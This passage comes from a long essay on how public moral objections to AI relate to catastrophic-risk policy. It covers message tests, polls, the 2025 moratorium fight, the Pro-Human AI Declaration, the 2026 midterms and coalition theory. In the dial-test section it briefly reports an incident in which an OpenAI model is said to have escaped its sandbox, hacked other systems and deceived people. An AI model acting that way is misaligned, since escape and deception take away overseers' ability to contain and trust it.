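| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the 15 newcomers lowered their estimates, as some might have if reminders of death made people defensive. The share of the audience who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

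But 93% of them agreed at least somewhat before the event, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll with the same wording. The study had no comparison group and did not survey the audience again a month later. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness toward a speaker who was still in the room, although the survey was anonymous. Soares is also a co-author of the paper. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their minds, so the fall among experts is very weak evidence.

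The event therefore shows that a long explanation can move willing listeners who are new to the subject, but it provides no evidence about people who would never attend. Field's short warnings barely moved AI researchers, which suggests that a few paragraphs are much less persuasive than an hour of conversation.

### A real incident

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, combined the two approaches in dial tests, in which participants turn a dial up or down as they listen so researchers can see which lines they like. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

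The script began with present problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, and then moved on to catastrophe. In the first round, it supported the section on catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full story emerged of what became known as the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and then hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

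This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that people judge a danger by the examples they can recall, and it suggests that their last-placed theme might do better after a concrete case than in a single sentence. But the evidence is thin. Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not account for the whole effect.

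The claim that AI makes people dumber tested poorly because users did not think it had happened to them. Engagious replaced it with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which is close to a moral objection about dignity. The new claim scored much better and appealed to both liberals and conservatives, though slightly more to liberals.

Participants also supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Three of these resemble alignment policy: government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, and an emergency "kill switch". Campaigners may therefore be able to win approval for safety rules without persuading people that AI could cause extinction. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

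Explaining AI more accurately may weaken warnings about loss of control, though no experiment seems to have tested this. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports experiments with different definitions of AI. The two most effective definitions taught people that AI detects patterns in data, and made them think less about AI as sentient or conscious. Engagious' participants, by contrast, responded to the Hugging Face story by talking about *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A system doesn't have to be conscious to escape from a test environment, but people who picture AI as a harmless calculator may find an escape harder to believe.

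### Moral language

Since so many objections to AI are moral, campaigners might also describe alignment policy in moral terms. One way to do this, called moral reframing, is to argue for a position using values the audience already holds, even if the speaker does not share them. The best-known research on it is by the social scientists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. In one of their experiments, conservatives became more favorable to protecting the environment after reading about pollution as contamination, an appeal to purity, but not after reading about the harm it does. Neither message changed liberals' views. In a later study, conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage when a message described gay couples as "proud and patriotic Americans". Willer and others have since used appeals to patriotism, family and tradition to widen support for economically left-wing candidates,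 although not every experiment on reframing has worked.

Nobody appears to have published a test of alignment policy framed in terms of purity, loyalty or religion. One group of researchers tried moral reframing on AI, but their aim was to make conservatives more comfortable with the technology. There is also less disagreement for reframing to overcome, because large majorities in both parties already want AI to stay under human control, whereas Feinberg and Willer's messages moved conservatives toward a position that liberals already held. The remaining disagreement is mostly about government, and it isn't clear that an appeal to purity would make a conservative trust a federal agency.

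*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing this on AI. In three experiments with 4,756 Americans, some participants read moral arguments against either crime-surveillance technology or algorithms that help with hiring. These arguments were about harm, unfairness or lost liberty. Others read practical arguments about cost and inefficiency, and a control group read only a neutral description. The researchers did not use a purity argument.

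Moral and practical arguments turned people against the technology about equally well, with effects of 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations, which is large for a short text. After reading moral arguments, people also said their view was more closely tied to their basic beliefs about right and wrong (by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations), while practical arguments slightly weakened that tie (by 0.10 to 0.20). Readers of moral arguments reported more anger and disgust, which may help explain the difference.

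In the last experiment, the researchers measured willingness to compromise. They told participants they were negotiating with someone who held the opposite opinion. The two could choose from six policies, ranging from full use of the hiring algorithm to none, and would earn money only if they chose the same one. People who had read the moral arguments conceded slightly less than the control group (0.16 standard deviations) and were more favorable toward a political candidate who refused all concessions.

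A campaign that wants a ban and has the votes for it might therefore prefer moral arguments, while one that has to bargain over the details of a testing law might do better with arguments about cost and reliability. The effect on compromise was small, and participants bargained minutes after reading the text, but this is the only one of these experiments in which people had to give something up for their opinion.

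### How much voters care

Even a persuasive message may not change policy if people don't think the subject is important. Political scientists use "salience" to mean how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, as distinct from their opinion of it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when salience is low, lobbyists and officials settle the matter among themselves.

In June 2025 their foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. But when asked about AI's effects, 57% were worried about jobs and 60% about relationships between people. Among parents, 52% worried that their child might befriend an AI and 69% that their child might fall in love with one. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would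 benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one part of a system that is making their lives harder, and that it is easier to raise concern about AI through subjects they already care about.

A year later AI still ranked low in American politics, despite much more news about it. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, voters put the economy, health care and the war with Iran first, according to Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). An AP-NORC poll reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. That spring, 6% of senior congressional aides surveyed in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought that AI or data centers would be among voters' top three issues, compared with 93% for inflation and 37% for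 health care. The survey measures what aides believe about voters, but aides help decide which bills get attention.

Voters widely agree on regulating AI but give the issue low priority. Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in an April survey, most voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China. Neither party has claimed the issue, and in July 2026, 51% of people told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party's AI policies. Politicians lose little by ignoring these opinions as long as voters decide on other issues, such as grocery prices.

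Data centers may be changing this. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effect on the environment grew over the year to September 2026. EconoTimes reports a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their own community. In the Annenberg survey, 49% were opposed and 21% were in favor. People who live near a data center can go to a planning meeting about it, which they can't do about a dangerous AI capability.

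## Coalitions and laws of 2025 and 2026

Surveys and experiments record what people tell researchers, while campaigns and laws show what people with different objections to AI have been willing to demand together and whether they got it. Campaigns have no control groups, so it is much easier to establish which side won than why it won.

### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years. Congress had no general AI law of its own to put in place of the states' rules. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was there, according to Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. (MAGA, for "Make America Great Again", is Trump's movement.)

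Senate Republicans made the ban a condition of federal funding, and the two sides disagreed about how much funding this affected. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states with AI rules would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the wording put $42 billion of broadband funding at risk. Her committee press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

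These people had different reasons for their opposition. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and former school counselor, feared losing a law that Texas had just passed to protect children from AI. Greene objected that the clause violated states' rights. According to The Markup (2025), Republican senators who broke with their party also warned of deepfakes and lost jobs. Cantwell talked about robocalls and self-driving cars. Some religious objections went much further. Joe Allen, who then worked on Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, told Woolf that he considered building AI "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". Groups worried about existential risk also opposed the clause, but most politicians argued about present harms and who should make the laws.

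Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, tried to save it through a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. According to Inside Privacy, the deal would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. It collapsed after Bannon and others protested to Blackburn's office, and Blackburn and Cantwell proposed removing the whole clause. The Senate did so on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting to keep it.

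The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition. Since Tillis cast the only vote to keep the clause, Cruz must have voted to delete his own proposal, presumably because he had already lost. Republicans could have passed the clause without any Democrats, so the outcome depended on a handful of Republican senators. It is also easier to unite people against a law than for one, because opponents can have different reasons and don't have to agree on what the states should do instead. The vote shows that people with very different objections can defeat the technology industry on something it wants badly, but not that moral objections to AI were decisive. A senator who cares about states' rights might have opposed a moratorium on state regulation whatever the subject.

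Opponents of the ten-year ban on state AI laws also protected laws that few of them had mentioned. The ban would have covered the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed for the largest AI developers.

In November 2025, Republican lawmakers tried again to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed officials to draft a national law that would override them, except those on child safety. The order made no such exception for laws about catastrophic risk, which suggests that the White House thought child-safety laws would be harder to attack.

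In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, published a 269-page draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This might have tempted people who mainly fear catastrophe, but it would have done little for those who mainly want state consumer protection. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected, and a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The dispute over who may regulate AI was still going on in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy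 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Some of the moratorium's opponents later drew up a statement of what they supported. The Future of Life Institute, which has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from technology, brought conservative, progressive, religious and labor groups to New Orleans in January 2026 and published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on March 4. It has 33 principles under five themes, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34. According to the declaration's preamble, AI companies are in a "race to replace" people as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs.

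The signatories include Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the presidents of the National Association of Evangelicals and the American Federation of Teachers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America also signed. The declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organizations, but the second number is less impressive than it looks because several organizations appear twice and one is a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence.

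The principles sort roughly as follows, depending on whether they answer moral objections to uses of AI or the catastrophic risks that experts rank highly:

| What the principle answers | Number | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Moral objections to uses | 11 | Family and community bonds; child protection; children's right to grow; testing chatbots for harm to mental health; no deceptive identity; no behavioral addiction; no AI personhood; data rights; psychological privacy; avoiding enfeeblement; loyalty in professions such as therapy and law |
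| Catastrophic risks | 7 | No superintelligence race; off-switch; independent oversight; no monopolies; democratic authority over major transitions; avoiding lock-in; independent safety standards |
| Both | 6 | Human control; power to override AI; no reckless architectures; labeling of AI content; liberty; criminal penalties for executives |
| General corporate conduct | 9 | Honesty about capabilities; shared prosperity; no bailouts; genuine value; trustworthiness; no liability shield; developer liability; no regulatory capture; traceable failures |

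Governments could extend several of these measures to other dangers. Testing chatbots before release, for example, is meant to prevent suicides, but a government that can run those tests has most of what it needs to test for other risks.

An organization founded to prevent disasters thus published a text with more principles about uses than about catastrophes. Yet the declaration leaves out most of the uses that people rate worst. It has no rule against AI judges, AI clergy or AI art. It would forbid AI to control weapons of mass destruction, but it does not mention drones that choose whom to kill. The only principle that covers an adult's romance with a chatbot is the general one that AI should not replace family, friendship and faith communities. Most of the principles about uses concern children, manipulation and personal data, which may be where a union, an evangelical association and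 a group of progressive Democrats could most easily agree.

The principles about human control cover concerns from both lists. One says that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". People who think no machine should sentence a defendant can support that, as can people who fear a system that nobody can switch off. Another principle addresses both kinds of concern by calling for criminal penalties for executives over catastrophic harm or prohibited products aimed at children.

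Vague wording also helps hold the coalition together. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the version dated to the New Orleans meeting, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The declaration would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it, but one signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, runs Microsoft's AI division and leads a team there that aims to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. "Pro-human" may be the kind of term that holds together what is sometimes called a conflationary alliance, a coalition whose members understand their shared term differently.

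The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported the spirit of the declaration but issued a separate statement calling work an essential element of human dignity. The institute asked for stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection, and it rejected the idea that the spread of AI is inevitable. The declaration's preamble condemns the replacement of workers, but none of its 33 principles forbids it.

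The institute also tested the declaration on 1,004 likely voters in February. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred an approach in which people stay in charge, and 10% preferred fast development with few rules. Among those who had voted for Trump, 73% chose the first approach, compared with 89% of Kamala Harris's voters. These are some of the results for particular principles:

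| Principle | Agree |
|---|---|
| People can understand, limit and override AI | 85% |
| Operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | 83% |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment | 77% |
| AI must not self-replicate, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% |
| AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith and community | 72% |
| No superintelligence until it is proven safe and has public support | 69% |

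The question about the two approaches was not neutral, because the first combined human control with protection for children, relationships and privacy, while the second left safety mostly to engineers and the market. Anyone who cared about just one item in the first would probably have chosen it. The results for single principles are more useful, though they all fall between 69% and 85%, which suggests that people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding limit on AI. Still, they show that voters who want to protect children from chatbots don't reject rules about shutdown and superintelligence. The poll had no question about which principle people would give up to get another.

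### Humans First and the demand for testing

Humans First, one of the declaration's signatories, asks for rules of both kinds. It began inside the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, and then became independent. Allen left Bannon's podcast to help start it. Its chair is Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who co-founded Women for Trump, and it also employs organizers from the left.

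In March 2026 the group toured the country holding town halls. Spitfire News reports that more than fifty people attended one in a Manhattan church, where all three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organizing. The organizers asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. The group also lobbied for a Florida bill that would have required a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. It passed the state senate, but the Republican speaker of the house would not hold a vote on it.

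Spitfire News saw trouble in the alliance, whose members object to the same product but don't necessarily want the same law. Nearly everyone at the Manhattan meeting was worried about mass surveillance, yet a law like Florida's would probably make adults upload identity documents to prove their age. Some critics on the left also distrust Republicans who promise to protect children online, because they expect them to use the same laws to keep information about gay and transgender people from teenagers.

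In May, Humans First turned to the experts' concerns. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed its letter asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before their release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they wrote that such models could soon help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that about three dozen of the signatories were church leaders, which is more than half. The signatories also mentioned children, workers and the American way of life.

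A group that began at the Center for AI Safety organized the letter, and the other signatories included a Future of Life Institute staff member, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The pastors' signatures therefore don't mean that they had ranked the dangers of AI and put bioweapons first. But signing was voluntary, and the letter shows that religious conservatives will sign on to the central demand of alignment policy when someone they trust asks them.

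They did not get what they asked for that month. Most of the White House favored light regulation, and even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval. A few days after the letter, Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI. The article also said that many religious Christians see AI as a "false god", and cited a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

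### Pastors, parents and neighbors

Local campaigns often begin with one person's experience. The Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a reprint of a New York Times report from spring 2026, follows several people who had never been politically active. Michael Grayston, a pastor at an evangelical church in Austin, Texas, learned that a marriage had almost broken up over a friend's attachment to an AI companion. He invited the head of a local AI safety nonprofit to his church for an hour's discussion, and has since spoken at other churches and helped write material for other faith leaders. He wants what he calls common-sense regulation.

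Jack Gardner, a musician in Boise, Idaho, was angry that AI companies had trained their systems on copyrighted songs. He and his wife Cathryn, a teacher, started a local branch of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt AI development. The branch had ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition. PauseAI had 30 active city groups, up from five in 2025.

Both men started by objecting to a particular use of AI and ended up working with an organization that worries about much larger dangers. That may be because safety organizations already had speakers and money. The New York Times reports that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar have funded some of them, and that several have ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with AI risk. Grayston and the Gardners had their complaints before they met anyone from a safety group, so their stories don't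 support the industry's allies, who use such links to dismiss the backlash as the work of "doomers". Two cases don't show how often this happens, and most people who dislike AI art or AI companions have presumably never joined anything.

Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Wolcott, Indiana, had a more practical complaint. They learned that a data center would be built within 300 yards of their home and use more than four million gallons of water a day. Bart feared for the pond where he fishes for bass. He sued, and he paid for a campaign to unseat the three county officials who had supported the project. The Snyders call themselves hard-core Republicans, but Bart no longer cares about anyone's party. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," he said.

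That spring, a man opposed to AI threw a firebomb at the gate of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### The November 2026 midterms

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and they sided against data centers in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Some Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned all data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

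Several of the Ohio bans won over 70% of the vote, which would be difficult in a Republican-leaning state without support from both parties. Conserve Ohio, the campaign behind many of them, is bipartisan. Voters complained mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Someone who votes against a data center for these reasons may be happy with AI, and might have voted the same way against a warehouse or a steel mill. The measures are strong evidence that people will vote against data centers, but weak evidence of what they think of AI products.

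The race for Congress is even harder to interpret. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One of the two main networks, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

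| Race | AI industry spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th district, House | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
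| Alabama's 2nd district, House | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

The last two rows come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which gives a lower South Carolina figure of almost $4.1 million.

Bores co-authored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers, and his primary drew more than a quarter of all the AI campaign money. The pro-regulation side outspent its opponents by nearly two to one but lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a nominee friendly to the industry.

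In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won. Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his successful Senate campaign in Ohio. According to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in building data centers. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that hostility to AI helped to shape several of these races.

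However, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost, including some backed by the pro-regulation side. We would expect this in a good year for Democrats, whatever voters thought about AI. Voters had also told pollsters that they cared much more about living costs and health care than about AI. Ruddock, who is pleased with the results, concedes that statewide victories rarely depend on a single issue. White's count of nine industry defeats in the first twelve competitive races called also somewhat overstates the AI industry's losses, because it includes races where the money came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone.

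Politicians may draw conclusions from the election that the evidence doesn't justify, and those conclusions could matter more than what the voters meant. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Ed Markey, a Democratic senator who fought the moratorium, promised that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

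### Laws about uses and laws about catastrophes

Legislators have answered the two kinds of worry mostly in separate laws. These are some of the main ones:

| Rule | Main effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular uses** | | |
| Take It Down Act, United States | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without consent, including deepfakes | Signed May 2025 |
| Illinois therapy law | Bars AI from providing therapy | Signed August 2025 |
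| California SB 243 | Requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against suicide and extra protections for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| School bans, New York City and Los Angeles | Stop some or all students from using generative AI | Announced September 2026 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Bans AI tools that undress people in pictures, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Applies since December 2, 2026 |
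| **Catastrophic risks** | | |
| California SB 53 | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days; protects whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adds annual independent audits of large developers | From 2027, with audits from 2028 |

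The details of the New York law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those of the Illinois audits from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026), New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Both are school district decisions, so they could end sooner than a statute would.

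The laws about uses tend to forbid a use or set conditions on it, and they apply to anyone who offers the product. The laws about catastrophic risk apply to a few very large companies and rely mainly on disclosure. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below the Delphi study's million deaths, so a law can cover events that the experts would have scored as merely severe.

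The European Union's AI Act, which the nudification ban amends, comes closest to serving both purposes. It prohibits some uses and makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce large-scale risks. But the amendment that added the ban also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps judges or screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European politicians therefore acted on one of the public's strongest objections, the one that cost industry less to address, and delayed acting on another.

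The same governments have often passed both kinds of law. California, New York and Illinois all have safety laws for large developers and restrictions on AI companions or AI therapy. In autumn 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 within weeks of each other, though he vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots. The overlap may reflect the politics of those states more than any coalition, since all three have Democratic governors and legislatures that regulate many industries. Republican-led Florida and Texas have shown more interest in protecting children than in supervising developers.

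Some legislators have worked on both protecting children online and regulating advanced AI. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's senate, had earlier sponsored a law against addictive social media feeds for children. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced two bills in autumn 2025, one to ban AI companions for minors and the other to make developers submit advanced systems for government evaluation. Ted Cruz, by contrast, co-wrote the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes, and then led the fight for a moratorium on state AI regulation.

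Advocacy groups overlap more than legislators do. Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute is spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has told state agencies to work with the institute on harm from AI companions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and pays for much of the campaign for safety laws, but Humans First, one of the strongest supporters of mandatory testing, tells candidates not to take Anthropic's money.

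## Whether alignment advocates should build on moral objections

People who fear an AI catastrophe have campaigned alongside pastors, parents and unions, but they disagree about whether they should. The main argument for doing so is that it adds supporters. Few voters put AI among their top concerns, and many of those who feel strongly about it object to a particular use, such as a chatbot that befriends their child. If these people would also support testing or audits, a campaign for alignment policy can gain allies it would not win by talking about extinction.

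Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that ignoring such people is also dangerous. It suggests that the attack on Sam Altman's home may have been a foreseeable result of a technical community raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn anger into political action. One man's crime is weak evidence for that, but it is reasonable to think that frightened people need legal ways to act on their fear.

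### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reason

Allies with different motives can work together if they agree on what to do and leave open why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that courts often do this. Judges with incompatible theories of free speech may still agree that the police should not have arrested a certain protester. People in this position agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling the underlying principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. Sunstein thinks this keeps societies stable and lets people who differ deeply show one another respect.

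Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted to reconcile researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, with researchers who worry about far more advanced systems. They argue that an incompletely theorized agreement suits this dispute because nobody is likely to resolve it soon and some practical decisions can't wait. Their examples include international rules on military AI, where the two camps were already cooperating, and measures against AI-generated disinformation. A joint proposal would also last longer, because it would not depend on any particular forecast of how capable AI will become.

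Stix and Maas support this with two historical cases. In 2003 two prominent scientists, K. Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, quarreled in public over nanotechnology, and the press reduced the field to their dispute. Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to influence policy as a result. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped to prepare the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show that a mass coalition would hold, because the allies in the missile case were mostly scientists and other scholars, who have much more in common than an evangelical pastor and a machine-learning researcher do.

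Stix and Maas also acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. People who never discuss their reasons can't tell when their agreement will break down, and they may rush into one policy when a longer argument would have led both sides to a better one. The worst outcome, in their view, is an agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which hides the disagreement without producing any rule.

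### When allies mean different things by one word

In *Conflationary Alliances*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes how people with different ideas of justice can team up to fight for "justice", and suggests that the same may be true of "safety" and "alignment". Such alliances depend on the shared word staying vague, and they are under constant strain because anyone who tries to clarify it risks breaking them up.

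Suppose parents and alignment researchers campaign together for "safe AI". The parents want a chatbot that will never encourage a teenager to harm herself, and the researchers want systems that won't deceive the people testing them. A company could then offer parental controls, which are cheap, and a legislator could call a law requiring them a safe AI act. The campaign would have succeeded without getting the researchers what they wanted.

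Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sees a problem beyond wording. He argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that nobody yet knows which safety policies will prove useful, so advocates will have to keep changing their demands. Which policies help depends, for example, on how competitive Chinese models are and on how much computing power companies use to train a model rather than to run it. A cap on the size of training runs would do little about a system that becomes dangerous by thinking for longer. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes his prediction that a movement would be "captured by reductive overtones" and end up promoting misguided proposals.

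Members of a coalition may also turn on one another. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides, since construction unions build the data centers that other workers want to stop. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out that some of the industry's opponents see AI as a threat to human existence while others dismiss that idea as industry hype. Worse conflicts could come later, because many alignment researchers hope to use AI to help make AI safe, and someone who considers the technology blasphemous is unlikely to approve.

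But political movements can change their demands without falling apart. The Environmental Defense Fund began in 1967 as a campaign against the pesticide DDT and now works mainly on climate change. Vague language can also be useful. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices, and says that people need the abstract kind to write a constitution. A declaration of principles can therefore be vague without being dishonest. Critch does not reject alliances that rely on vague language, as long as their organizers say openly that members mean different things by the same word.

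Critch's and Leicht's warnings conflict. A precise demand, like the one to delete a clause from the 2025 budget bill, leaves little room for confusion but soon goes out of date, while a broad demand lasts longer but invites confusion. One way around this is to demand an institution, such as an agency with the power to test models and revise its own tests. The coalition would then have to agree on who decides, which is easier than agreeing on every threshold.

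### What moral conviction does to politics

Michael Inzlicht and Victória Oldemburgo de Mello found that many opponents of AI say no benefit would change their minds, and they worry about how this affects public debate. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) makes this complaint in an essay titled *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. Inzlicht, who introduces the essay, says that people now hold strong opinions about AI that they sometimes refuse to examine. Neither rules out moral opposition altogether. In her later essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it actually is.

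Research on other subjects supports their concern. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, review studies that asked people how far their view of an issue reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. The stronger this moral conviction, the more people treat their opinion as a fact that holds everywhere, and the further they want to stay from anyone who disagrees. (In some experiments they literally sat further away.)

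Moral conviction also affects how people judge institutions. When the US Supreme Court ruled on physician-assisted suicide in 2006, people with strong moral views judged the ruling by whether they agreed with it, regardless of how legitimate they had thought the court was beforehand. In an experiment, participants read about legal decisions and then received a questionnaire and a pen. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision had gone against their moral convictions.

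Moral objections are awkward for alignment policy, which mostly tries to create bodies whose judgment people will trust. A person who thinks AI therapists are inherently wrong won't care that a government laboratory has found one safe. They may even see that finding as a license for something evil.

In three studies, Ryan (2017, *No Compromise*) found that people with moralized attitudes, including on economic issues, oppose compromise, punish politicians who compromise and pass up material gains. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, how extreme people's positions were and whether they saw an issue as a question of right and wrong predicted their refusal better than how important they considered the issue. So a campaigner can't avoid this resistance to compromise by recruiting people who care only moderately about AI, if those people still see it in moral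 terms.

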